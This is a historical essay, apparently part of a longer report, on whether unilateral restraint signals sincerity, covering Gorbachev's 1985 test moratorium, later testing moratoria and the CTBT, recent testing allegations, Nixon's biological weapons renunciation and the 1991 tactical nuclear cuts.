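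Washington's account of the earlier testing halt was one-sided, but it supported a reasonable concern that the Soviets could secretly prepare new tests during a moratorium. Gorbachev could not dispel that concern by continuing not to test. The Soviets had ended the earlier halt after almost 34 months, so 19 months without a test proved nothing to an official who expected them to do the same again.

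The State Department also told its embassies that the Soviets had twice declared a halt to deploying medium-range missiles, in 1983 and in the spring of 1985, and had gone on deploying them. If that was right, it was better evidence than the events of 1961, because Gorbachev himself had declared the second halt.

### Had the Soviets "finished their tests"?

Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would therefore stop the United States from catching up. The State Department claimed more narrowly, in its cable to embassies, that the Soviets would not need to test for the next five months because they had significantly accelerated testing in recent weeks, with several tests in the last week alone.

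Officials probably believed this, because they repeated it in a draft letter from Reagan to Gorbachev, who would have known whether it was false. In the draft, they accused Moscow of completing its "essential testing for 1985". They also had a precedent, since in 1958 the Soviets announced a halt days after finishing a large series. But the cable to embassies did not include the number of tests or a comparison with an ordinary summer, so it does not show how unusual the burst was.

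Even a large burst of testing beforehand explains only the start of the halt. If the Soviets had done enough testing to last until the end of 1985, each renewal after that meant giving up useful tests. They also resumed testing in February 1987, so they had plainly not finished. The State Department's suspicion was a fair reason to give the announcement little weight in August 1985, but it largely no longer applied by the summer of 1986, and Reagan's stronger version of it was wrong.

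### Weapons that still needed testing

The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler writes that Washington saw Gorbachev's moratorium as a cynical attempt to blunt its nuclear modernization plans. The United States was in the middle of a programme that Reagan had begun in 1981, with a new bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernization had started earlier and had slowed by 1985, so a halt on equal terms would have held back the American programme more than the Soviet one.

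In August 1985, Reagan said that the United States lagged behind the Soviet Union in perfecting sophisticated weapons and would join a permanent ban only after it had caught up, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet*. Whichever side was ahead, he wanted to test more weapons. On 23 December he formally decided that the country would have to test for as long as it and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security.

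Some officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to stop the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for defences against ballistic missiles, partly in space. Some of the beam weapons under study would have drawn their power from a nuclear explosion, so researchers could not develop them without nuclear tests. Reagan had resolved not to trade SDI for Soviet arms cuts.

This suspicion had some basis. A Soviet paper for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy and space weapons. The paper dates from more than a year after Gorbachev announced the moratorium, so it does not necessarily show why he stopped testing.

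Soviet fear of SDI is also a poor test of sincerity, since a government may sincerely want to end testing because it fears what the other side will build. But that fear matters for reassurance, because American officials could accept that Gorbachev would really stop testing and still think he hoped to gain from it. European chemical firms could view the American proposal on CFC sprays in much the same way.

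### A private letter and a public broadcast

A Soviet diplomat delivered Gorbachev's letter to the State Department on 28 July, and Soviet television broadcast the announcement the next day. Matlock later called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Bidgood and Revill think the timing may have influenced Reagan's response, and they advise governments to discuss such steps privately first.

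The American complaint about the publicity was weaker than it sounded. In the draft reply to Gorbachev, Reagan was to say that he had learned of the immediate publicity "with regret and some surprise". Yet on the day the letter came, the State Department told the White House that such an announcement had been widely expected. Gorbachev had also already proposed a joint halt privately, in a letter of 10 June. In a memorandum of 18 July, *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*, Matlock (1985) listed that letter among those Reagan had not yet answered.

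The White House was just as quick to publicize its own offer. After reading Gorbachev's letter, officials hurried to invite Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada, so that they could announce the invitation "as a counter to the Soviet ploy". Reagan's spokesman told reporters about it on 29 July, shortly before the Soviet broadcast. The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed it as a distraction. American embassies had instructions to deny that the invitation was a response to the moratorium. The denial was half true, since Matlock's memorandum shows that the staff had begun preparing the invitation before Gorbachev wrote, but they timed it to answer him.

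### Two offers that did not meet

The invitation built on Reagan's proposal, in a September 1984 speech, that each side's experts visit the other's test sites. It now came without conditions, and the Soviets could bring whatever equipment they thought necessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in June that this could backfire. If the US government then barred instruments that might be useful for spying, the Soviets could accuse it of "bad faith". They might also take measurements at the site and declare that these only confirmed what distant instruments had already shown.

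Reagan's offer to let Soviet experts measure a test in Nevada and Gorbachev's offer of a halt addressed different problems. Measuring an explosion at the test site helps to enforce the 150-kiloton limit, but policing a complete halt means being sure that no explosion takes place at all. Gorbachev could not send a team to Nevada without appearing to accept that testing would continue, and if Reagan had accepted the halt, there would have been no explosions there to measure.

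Gorbachev tried to meet the American objection by offering inspections to verify a joint halt. This was a change in the Soviet position, since in 1963 Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections a year. By August 1986 a private group had also installed monitoring instruments in the Soviet Union. The American answer stayed the same. The White House had said in December 1985 that better verification was a separate question from a moratorium. It would consider a complete ban only after deep cuts in arsenals, a better balance of conventional forces, and a reduced American dependence on nuclear deterrence, and inspections could not satisfy any of those conditions.

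Washington dismissed the moratorium in 1985 because it held that the United States needed to keep testing, the reason Reagan gave in his order of 23 December. No offer of inspections could have met that objection. American officials did press for verification for years, but it was not the deciding issue in 1985.

### What the halt cost Gorbachev

By Bowen's standard, a halt that angered the Soviet military should have been strong evidence of sincerity, and American analysts found signs that this one had angered it. On 20 August 1986 the government service that monitored foreign broadcasts issued a confidential analysis, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder. The service's analysts thought Gorbachev had extended the halt that week mainly to impress Reagan's critics in Western Europe and America, but they also noticed how hard he was working to justify it to his own people.

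In a televised speech on 18 August, Gorbachev acknowledged letters from citizens who were alarmed that the Americans were still testing. The next day senior party officials, most of them responsible for domestic affairs, summoned editors and propaganda workers to tell them how to present the decision. General Nikolay Chervov, who spoke for the General Staff on arms control, had said in June that a side that stops testing "falls significantly behind". The commentator Aleksandr Bovin had told Soviet viewers in May that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it."

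Some of this was publicity, since a government that wants credit for a sacrifice will mention what it gave up. In March, Gorbachev had told the leaders of six non-aligned countries that his government had paid "a certain price". His remarks on Soviet television are better evidence, because he had little to gain by telling his own citizens that he was taking a risk.

In *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*, Matlock read the same speech differently. He suggested that Gorbachev had taken a risk when he first proposed the halt, saw that it was winning over world opinion, and chose to increase the pressure instead of backing down. Matlock did not mention the Soviet military. He proposed a short public response, and John Poindexter, who had replaced McFarlane, added by hand, "Moratorium on unrealistic proposals."

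The disagreement between Matlock and the broadcast analysts matters because it changes how much the renewals should count. Suppose an American official in July 1985 thought there was a 20% chance that Gorbachev would pay a real price to end testing. (The figures are invented, as before.) If 80% of sincere leaders and 50% of insincere ones would announce a five-month halt after a burst of tests, the announcement should raise his estimate to about 29%. Suppose next that 60% of sincere leaders would keep it up for 19 months, but only 15% of insincere ones, because their generals would object. The official should then reach 50%:

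(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%

If Matlock was right, applause abroad made the halt worth continuing even for a propagandist. Assuming 40% of insincere leaders would therefore have persisted, the official's estimate that Gorbachev was sincere is only 27% after 19 months, slightly lower than after the announcement. The more popular the halt was with Western voters, the weaker it was as evidence of his sincerity.

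### What came of it later

American and Soviet experts met in Geneva six times over the year from July 1986 to discuss testing. A Soviet spokesman said after an early round that the Americans would not discuss "the essence of the matter", by which he presumably meant an end to testing. In September 1987, seven months after the Soviet halt ended, the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations. Experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988. Later that year the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. The treaties of the 1970s finally entered into force in December 1990.

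Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed by reviving the subject of limits on testing. A draft letter from August 1985, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* folder, gives some support for this. In it, Secretary of State George Shultz was to tell his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, that recent initiatives by both countries had drawn attention to testing and that they should use the "momentum". He would propose visits to each other's test sites, then ask the Senate to approve the two treaties and join the Soviets in announcing talks on a lower limit.

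Governments carried out the first two parts of that plan between 1988 and 1990. This suggests that the moratorium helped put testing on the agenda, but that the outcome followed American preferences. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits ten months before Gorbachev stopped testing, and the 1988 experiment required the Soviets to be testing again. The treaties that came into force limited the size of explosions but did not end them.

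The moratorium probably influenced Washington mostly through Congress and the allies, as the Soviet halt of 1958 had. By March 1986 both the Senate and the House had passed resolutions favouring a test ban, the House over the administration's opposition. This gave the State Department and the White House a reason to show some progress on testing. A government can respond to that pressure without changing its opinion of its rival.

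### Did the halt wear down distrust?

Some scholars think the moratorium won the Soviet Union some trust in the West, even though Washington dismissed it. Alan Collins, who has studied Gorbachev's diplomacy as a case of GRIT, argues that Soviet persistence with the moratorium "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion and distrust of Soviet motives". Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in their study of reciprocity between the great powers, find that it improved the Soviet image among the American public, American allies and "a few Reagan administration officials".

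These claims are plausible, but it is hard to separate the moratorium's effect from that of everything else Gorbachev did. He replaced the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in July 1985, shortly before the moratorium began, and while it lasted he met Reagan at Geneva and Reykjavik and proposed to abolish nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), the Soviets also accepted the American proposal to eliminate medium-range missiles and agreed to radical verification measures. An official who trusted Moscow more in 1988 than in 1985 could have had many reasons. To credit the moratorium with that change, we would want to find an official who changed his mind while it was in force and gave it as the reason. The private notes of 1985 and 1986 by Matlock, McFarlane's staff and the embassy do not show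 this.

In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed the abolition plan and an extension of the test halt together, so Reagan's reaction allows a rough comparison of the two. Several of his advisers called the plan propaganda. Reagan disagreed, writing in his diary on 3 February, "Some wanted to tag it as publicity stunt. I said no." He wanted to say that the two countries shared the goal and should work out the details, but he continued testing.

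Reagan responded more warmly to Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons than to the testing halt, because he already wanted a world without nuclear weapons but did not want to stop testing while the United States still needed them. By the theory of costly signals, the halt should have impressed him more. The Soviets were already observing it at some military disadvantage, while the plan had not yet required them to give up anything. Some of the plan's Soviet drafters even expected the Americans to refuse it, and wanted it partly for propaganda.

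The timing also suggests that the halt contributed little to the later thaw. If American trust had depended on it, relations should have suffered when the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987. Instead they continued to improve, and the treaty eliminating medium-range missiles followed within the year. The 19 months of restraint may already have built some trust, but the agreements on testing came after the Soviets resumed, when their officials were ready to let Americans measure explosions at the Soviet test site.

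## What did the testing moratoria of the 1990s achieve, and are they holding?

The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, but its own citizens soon made it hard to continue. In February 1989 an underground explosion at Semipalatinsk, the main test site, vented into the air over Kazakhstan. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes how public anger forced the government to close the site. The Soviets moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where they met protests from abroad and tested only once more, on 24 October 1990. Von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, argued against testing before and after he joined the Clinton White House in September 1993, so he is a well-placed but not neutral witness.

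In October 1991, a week after President George H. W. Bush announced cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would not test for a year. This halt was weaker evidence of sincerity than the one in 1985, when he stopped an active programme against the wishes of his generals. By 1991 he had lost his main test site and had not tested for almost a year, so even a leader with no interest in a ban might have made the same announcement. Still, the 1991 halt helped to change American law within a year, although Washington had dismissed the earlier one.

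### An argument for Congress

Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved that December, extended the halt and again asked the United States to join it. France suspended its own tests in April 1992. Democrats in Congress had long pressed Reagan and Bush to stop testing if other countries did, especially Russia. Russia now had, and members of both parties introduced a bill to halt American tests for a year. Congress passed a modified version as part of an energy spending bill, and Bush signed it in October 1992, according to von Hippel "very reluctantly". The main terms were:

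- The United States would not test for nine months.
- After that it could hold up to 15 tests before 30 September 1996, and only to fix specific problems of safety or reliability. Britain could take part in three of them.
- American testing would end completely on that date if other countries had stopped by then.

Britain had no test site of its own and used the one in Nevada, so Congress had in effect suspended British testing too.

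The senators behind the law could act without trusting Yeltsin, because their condition concerned what Russia did, and American instruments could detect sizeable explosions there. They did not have to persuade Bush either, because they had the votes to put the halt into a bill he was unwilling to veto. The Soviet halts of 1958 and 1985 had also put pressure on Washington through allies, voters and legislators, but in 1992 the legislators wrote the policy themselves.

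The Russian halt probably influenced some sponsors more than others. Mark Hatfield, a liberal Republican, had visited Hiroshima as a naval officer a month after the bombing and is unlikely to have needed Yeltsin's example. It could have mattered more to James Exon, a moderate Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. If Russia had still been testing, opponents could have told senators like Exon what Reagan told reporters in 1985, that the United States would fall behind.

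Von Hippel writes that Congress acted "in response" to Moscow. The order of events fits this, but the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the case for new warheads, and both houses had already voted in 1986 for non-binding resolutions favouring a test ban. The Russian halt was probably necessary for a law that made American restraint conditional on other countries' conduct, but it would hardly have been enough in 1985. Bidgood and Revill write that reciprocation can be "delayed or non-linear", so the 1985 moratorium may deserve some credit, since von Hippel thinks it had a substantial effect on Western public opinion. That effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened over the next six years.

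### Paying the laboratories not to test

When President Bill Clinton took office in January 1993, the law still allowed him to hold 15 tests. That spring the weapons laboratories asked his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all of them: six each for Los Alamos and Livermore, the two that design warheads, and three for Britain. She astonished her staff by saying she needed to learn more, and called a meeting of laboratory managers and outside experts, including von Hippel.

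The law set strict conditions for testing. A safety test had to try out a specific new safety feature in an existing warhead, and the only one available was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missiles, which the Navy had already refused. For a reliability test, the president had to certify to Congress that the test was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about any weapon. Two of the outsiders had political reasons for testing anyway. Sidney Drell, a physicist, thought the Senate would never approve a test ban treaty without the support of the laboratory directors, who wanted the tests. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, wanted to let the British test and thought the Americans might as well do so too. Von Hippel's account of these discussions does not mention any debate about whether Yeltsin was sincere.

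Von Hippel recalls that the director of a third laboratory, Sandia, then said in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt if the government paid them as much for not testing as it had for testing. The government did, and a White House official enforced a minimum weapons budget of $3.6 billion a year. The laboratories built powerful computers and a $3.5 billion laser centre to study warheads without exploding them. By 2019 annual spending was well above Cold War levels, although the United States had about 80% fewer operational weapons.

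This money made the American halt more durable but less impressive as a sacrifice. The same would be true of a solvent ban if the government also paid for factories to make the substitute. A foreign observer could reasonably conclude that the Americans would not need to test for a long time, but could also conclude that they had found another way to keep improving their weapons.

On 3 July 1993 Clinton announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons. He had sided with O'Leary against his defense secretary, his secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which by Bowen's standard should have made the decision convincing abroad. He admitted that more tests would bring some improvements, but thought other countries would then resume testing, and that the improvements were not worth the damage to American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He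 also threatened to order preparations for new tests, and to ask Congress to approve them, if another nation broke the moratorium. He extended the moratorium in 1994 and 1995.

### China and France finish their tests

By September 1993 American satellites had spotted preparations at the Chinese test site. Von Hippel wrote to the president's science adviser to urge that Clinton not carry out his threat. He argued that if the United States tested, Russia would too, Britain would follow with American permission, and it would be harder to win an indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995. Through an intermediary, he also asked Hu Side, the head of China's weapons laboratory, not to go ahead. China tested on 5 October, three months after Clinton's announcement.

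China went on testing until 29 July 1996, less than two months before governments began to sign a treaty banning all tests. Neither Clinton's threat nor American, Russian, British and French restraint had stopped it. The timing suggests that Beijing decided how many tests it needed and completed them before the deadline, much as the Soviets had before their halt of 1958.

China still gave something up when it stopped testing in 1996. It has tested 45 times, according to Real.gr's *CNN*, a Greek summary of a CNN report, and many of those tests were in the atmosphere and yielded limited data. All countries together have held more than 2,000 tests. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control expert, has argued that Chinese scientists may lack the data they need for modern weapons. If he is right, China accepted a permanent disadvantage by stopping, and the lack of data also gives it a stronger motive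 than the United States or Russia to test in secret.

Other states' restraint may have affected China indirectly. Clinton adopted the American law's deadline of September 1996 as his target for a treaty, and negotiators in Geneva met it after more than two years. China then had to choose between signing and remaining the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that still tested. That pressure could have influenced Chinese leaders even if their opinion of Washington and Moscow had not improved. Only records of their private discussions could show whether it had.

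France is a clearer case of what Patell and Guest call type shift. President François Mitterrand suspended testing in 1992, but his successor, Jacques Chirac, announced within weeks of taking office in 1995 that France would resume. It held six more tests before stopping for good in early 1996. A foreign government that had correctly judged Mitterrand to be sincere would still have been wrong to expect the suspension to last.

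Clinton did not carry out his threat after the Chinese or French tests, and the United States, Russia and Britain continued to refrain from testing. In 1961, the halt had ended within two weeks after the Soviet Union alone resumed testing. By 1993, Clinton had concluded that American warheads were reliable without tests, and he thought that matching China would do him more harm than good.

### A treaty without legal force

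The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and Clinton and 65 other national leaders signed it that day. It bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It enters into force only when 44 named states have all ratified it, and 36 of them had by 2019. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan had not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

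The treaty needed two-thirds of the US Senate, and in 1999 it failed to win a majority. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted against it. Some doubted that the laboratories could keep warheads reliable without tests, and others doubted that anyone could catch cheating. Senator Jon Kyl, who had quietly collected commitments to vote no, led a group that expected the United States to obey the treaty while other countries broke it. Russia had not tested for almost nine years by then, but this had not reassured Kyl's group. That is understandable, because the absence of large explosions is little evidence that a country isn't setting off ones too small to detect.

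Governments have mostly stopped testing all the same:

| State | Last acknowledged test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | October 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | 1992 | Signed, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| France | 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
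| India and Pakistan | May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 2017 | Not signed |

The established powers have needed tests less as their simulations have improved, though this is truer of the United States than of China. They also expect that if one country tested, others would follow. The experts Losey (2025) interviewed for *Experts*, a Defense News article, thought that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and use the chance to catch up. An American government that considers itself ahead therefore has a selfish reason to continue the moratorium, whatever it thinks of its rivals' honesty.

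The treaty's monitoring network also works, even though the treaty is not in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization running it, says it can detect explosions as small as about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty's other means of checking a suspicious event become available only once it is in force.

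### Suspicions below 500 tonnes

The current disputes are about explosions that the network might miss. American scientists regularly use ordinary explosives to blow up small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States regards these "subcritical" experiments as legal. It holds that the treaty forbids "supercritical" experiments, which do start such a reaction, even when they release very little energy.

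In May 2019 the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to this zero-yield standard. *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* (Kimball, 2019) reports that the Russian foreign minister called the charge "a crude provocation". American officials disagreed on how strongly to put it. A State Department report quoted in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2025) expressed only "concerns" about Russian compliance, but said that Russia's experiments had helped it improve its weapons, whether or not the experiments met the standard. Subcritical work at Nevada presumably helps the Americans too, so the benefit to Russia is not in itself evidence of cheating.

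In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and promised not to test as long as the United States did not. At the end of October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an arms control podcast, that the Energy Department tests warheads, not the Department of War, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others missile tests, and his vice-president and defense secretary did not clear this up.

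Officials defending the order gave it a more definite meaning. In February 2026, a day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that he suggested such testing had prompted Trump's order. He said China had used decoupling, which muffles a blast by setting it off in a large cavern. Eisenhower's science adviser had warned of this method in 1959.

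Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details eleven days later. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, and he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organization, agreed that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion but thought the tremor could have been natural, because the signal was weak and only one station had recorded it. Floyd's organization at first said that it had found nothing that day resembling a nuclear test. It later described two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not tell from the data what had caused them.

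China denies the charge and calls it a pretext for American tests, but it could do more to answer it. *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports Yeaw's claim that China refused, in talks with the United States, to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the Americans allow to their site in Nevada. Such a refusal looks bad but does not prove guilt, since a government may be hiding weakness, as Khrushchev's was. The United States could also help settle the question, but it has not ratified the treaty that would provide a way to investigate.

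China's clean record since 1996 does little to settle the matter either. Suppose an analyst gives a 20% chance that China secretly tests at very low yields, and that the network would fail to notice such a programme 95% of the time. (The figures are invented.) After years in which the network has detected no Chinese test, he should still put the chance at about 19%:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) = 0.19 / 0.99 ≈ 19%

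Better instruments would change this more than further years without a detected test. On 30 September 2026 the US government set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusation against China. US officials have also raised their suspicions with China in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

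### The halt in late 2026

No major power is known to have resumed testing. In mid-November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in an interview with Floyd, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, that none of the five recognized nuclear powers had tested since the mid-1990s. Floyd warned of a "domino effect" if one of them did. The American government would dispute Kommersant's claim, since it says that Russia and China have both held low-yield tests, but it has not announced a nuclear explosion of its own in the year since Trump's order. Yeaw said in February that the United States would return to testing, though not to huge explosions in the atmosphere.

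Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared again that nobody can win a nuclear war. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, and announced no arms control talks. A few days earlier, a senior Russian diplomat, Mikhail Ulyanov, urged the nuclear states to keep strictly to their voluntary moratoria. Digi24's Romanian report *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* quotes him as adding that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests.

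Russia says it will test if the United States does, and the United States says it will test on equal terms with countries it believes are already testing. Either government could therefore resume testing because it mistakenly believes another country has set off a bomb. The evidence that China has tested is a weak signal from a single station.

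## Who believed the US renunciation of biological weapons and the withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons?

Twice in the later Cold War, an American president went further than halting nuclear tests and gave up weapons the country already had, though no treaty required it. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and George H. W. Bush withdrew nuclear weapons from the army and much of the fleet in September 1991. After Nixon's decision, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then violated it on a huge scale. It responded to Bush within eight days with cuts of its own.

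### What Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use lethal or incapacitating biological weapons. It would limit its biological research to defence, such as immunization, and the Defense Department would recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks. He also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological weapons. Britain wanted to deal with biological and chemical weapons separately because it thought a ban on biological weapons would be easier to agree. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls the American announcement highly unusual and unanticipated.

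The army's Chemical Corps ran the programme. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) says it included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground. The country gave up little by closing it, because few people in the government wanted the weapons. The president's scientific advisers reported that germs acted slowly, stored badly and had unpredictable effects in the field. The stocks were limited, and the country had a large nuclear arsenal to deter attack. In November 1969 the National Security Council judged that the value of germ weapons for retaliation was "not great". It decided to keep chemical weapons, which it considered more useful.

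Nixon also had political reasons to act. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, which Soviet diplomats denounced as "a crime against humanity". Thousands of scientists had petitioned the government to review its policy, and the public had learned of open-air tests of nerve agent and of chemical weapons dumped at sea. Renouncing germ weapons relieved some of this pressure while the army went on using tear gas and herbicides. Nixon also did not have to defy the armed forces, since a historian quoted by Bidgood and Revill writes that military men "generally did not feel comfortable with these weapons". By Bowen's standard, the decision was therefore a weak signal.

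The United States may have given up more than it seemed to. The army had tested germ weapons extensively on land and at sea, and by its own calculations it had solved the main problems of a large-scale attack. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that the field trials had demonstrated the weapons' power to kill on a mass scale. On this view, Nixon was trying to mislead other countries into thinking germ weapons were not worth having, because American planners feared that poorer states would acquire them as a cheap answer to nuclear weapons. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to doing so.

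If this is right, Nixon sincerely believed in the danger but could not easily get credit for a sacrifice. To discourage poorer countries, he had to suggest that the weapons were nearly useless, but impressing Moscow would have required suggesting that they were useful.

### Destroying the stocks in public

The Americans then did a good deal to show that they had kept their word. From July 1971 they destroyed the stocks and converted the plants to other uses, and the press reported this widely. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas conclude in their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) that all of this information was "unquestionably available to" Soviet diplomats and intelligence officers. The government also published more about its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility, and he accepted.

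These steps could convince visitors that the weapons they knew about were gone, but not that the United States had no others, because a germ weapons laboratory is small and looks much like one that makes vaccines. A state might also destroy an old programme in front of journalists to help hide a new one.

### A treaty and a secret programme

The Soviet Union at first opposed the British proposal and insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons. American diplomats noticed signs of a change in August 1970, nine months after Nixon's announcement. In March 1971 the Soviets submitted a draft convention on biological weapons alone, which a White House official called a "substantial shift toward our position". On 5 August the American and Soviet governments released identical drafts. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development,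 production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for routine inspections.

Bidgood and Revill think Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons helped build momentum for the Biological Weapons Convention. That seems fair, since the United States could hardly have sponsored a ban while it kept an offensive programme. But the United States and the Soviet Union had other reasons to support it. Both cared much more about the talks on limiting long-range missiles and missile defences, and a quick agreement on biological weapons could help those talks. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China and under financial strain from the arms race. The British in effect complained about the result, because the superpowers had considerably weakened the draft. Nixon was privately dismissive of the convention.

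Meanwhile the Soviet Union was preparing to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, an introduction to Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, dates a massive expansion of the Soviet programme to the time of the signing. The Soviets had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and they now built by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of any country. It continued under the Russian government at least into the 1990s. The treaty alone would give the misleading impression that Nixon's example had worked.

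### Why Soviet officials doubted Nixon

Sergei Rogov, who directed the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for American studies, told Western researchers that the Soviet military would not have believed the Americans "regardless of what the US did to 'prove it'". He was a civilian recalling events years afterwards, and it suits a Russian official to explain the Soviet violation by mistrust. But the doubt has lasted, with Russian scholars still writing in 2023 that American work on biological weapons had continued after 1969.

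Soviet officials had also lied about biological weapons. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Leitenberg said that from 1949 Moscow had falsely accused the United States of using biological weapons all over the world, most famously in the Korean War. Officials who knew these charges were false might have been slow to trust American public statements.

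Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) summarizes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's evidence that American intelligence operatives made matters worse by spreading false stories of a secret programme that had survived Nixon's decision. They spread some of these stories through Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who worked for the FBI and the CIA. Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the United States was doing the same. They write that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of that part of the Soviet programme.

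Suppose a Soviet general in 1972 thinks there is a 40% chance that the American programme has really ended. (The figures are invented.) He expects 95% of governments that had ended a programme to destroy their stocks in public, and 60% of governments with a hidden one to do so as cover. The destruction should therefore raise his estimate to about 51%. Then a trusted agent reports a secret programme. If he thinks there is a 50% chance of such a report when the programme exists and a 5% chance when it does not, his estimate drops to about 10%:

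(0.40 × 0.95 × 0.05) / (0.40 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.50) = 0.019 / 0.199 ≈ 10%

The general would have good reason to give the agent's report more weight than the newspaper pictures, since the Americans did not seem to want him to have it. In Jervis's terms, the planted report would look like an index, while burning the stocks for the cameras would look like a signal. One part of the US government was undermining what another had spent two years demonstrating.

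The false reports explain only part of the Soviet programme, which was already forty years old when Nixon renounced biological weapons. Even if the Soviets had believed him, they might have continued or expanded the programme in the hope of being the only superpower with such weapons. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's evidence on anthrax points to fear of the Americans rather than a wish for monopoly, but it covers only one weapon in a large programme.

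The Soviet government accepted the treaty that Nixon's decision had made possible, but acted as if the United States had not really given up biological weapons. Its diplomats may have believed Nixon, or they may not have needed to, because the Soviet Union gave up little by signing if its military planned to continue its weapons program in secret.

### What Bush and Gorbachev cut in 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons, such as artillery shells, mines and the warheads of battlefield missiles, intended for use in or near the fighting. On 27 September 1991 Bush announced on television that the United States would remove most of its own from service regardless of what Moscow did, and he invited the Soviet Union to take parallel steps. Mikhail Gorbachev announced his reply on 5 October. Both leaders also changed the readiness of their long-range forces, which they had agreed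 two months earlier to reduce under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START).

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Withdraw them from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Make similar withdrawals; store the weapons and eliminate some |
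| Long-range bombers | Take them off alert | Take them off alert and put their weapons in depots |
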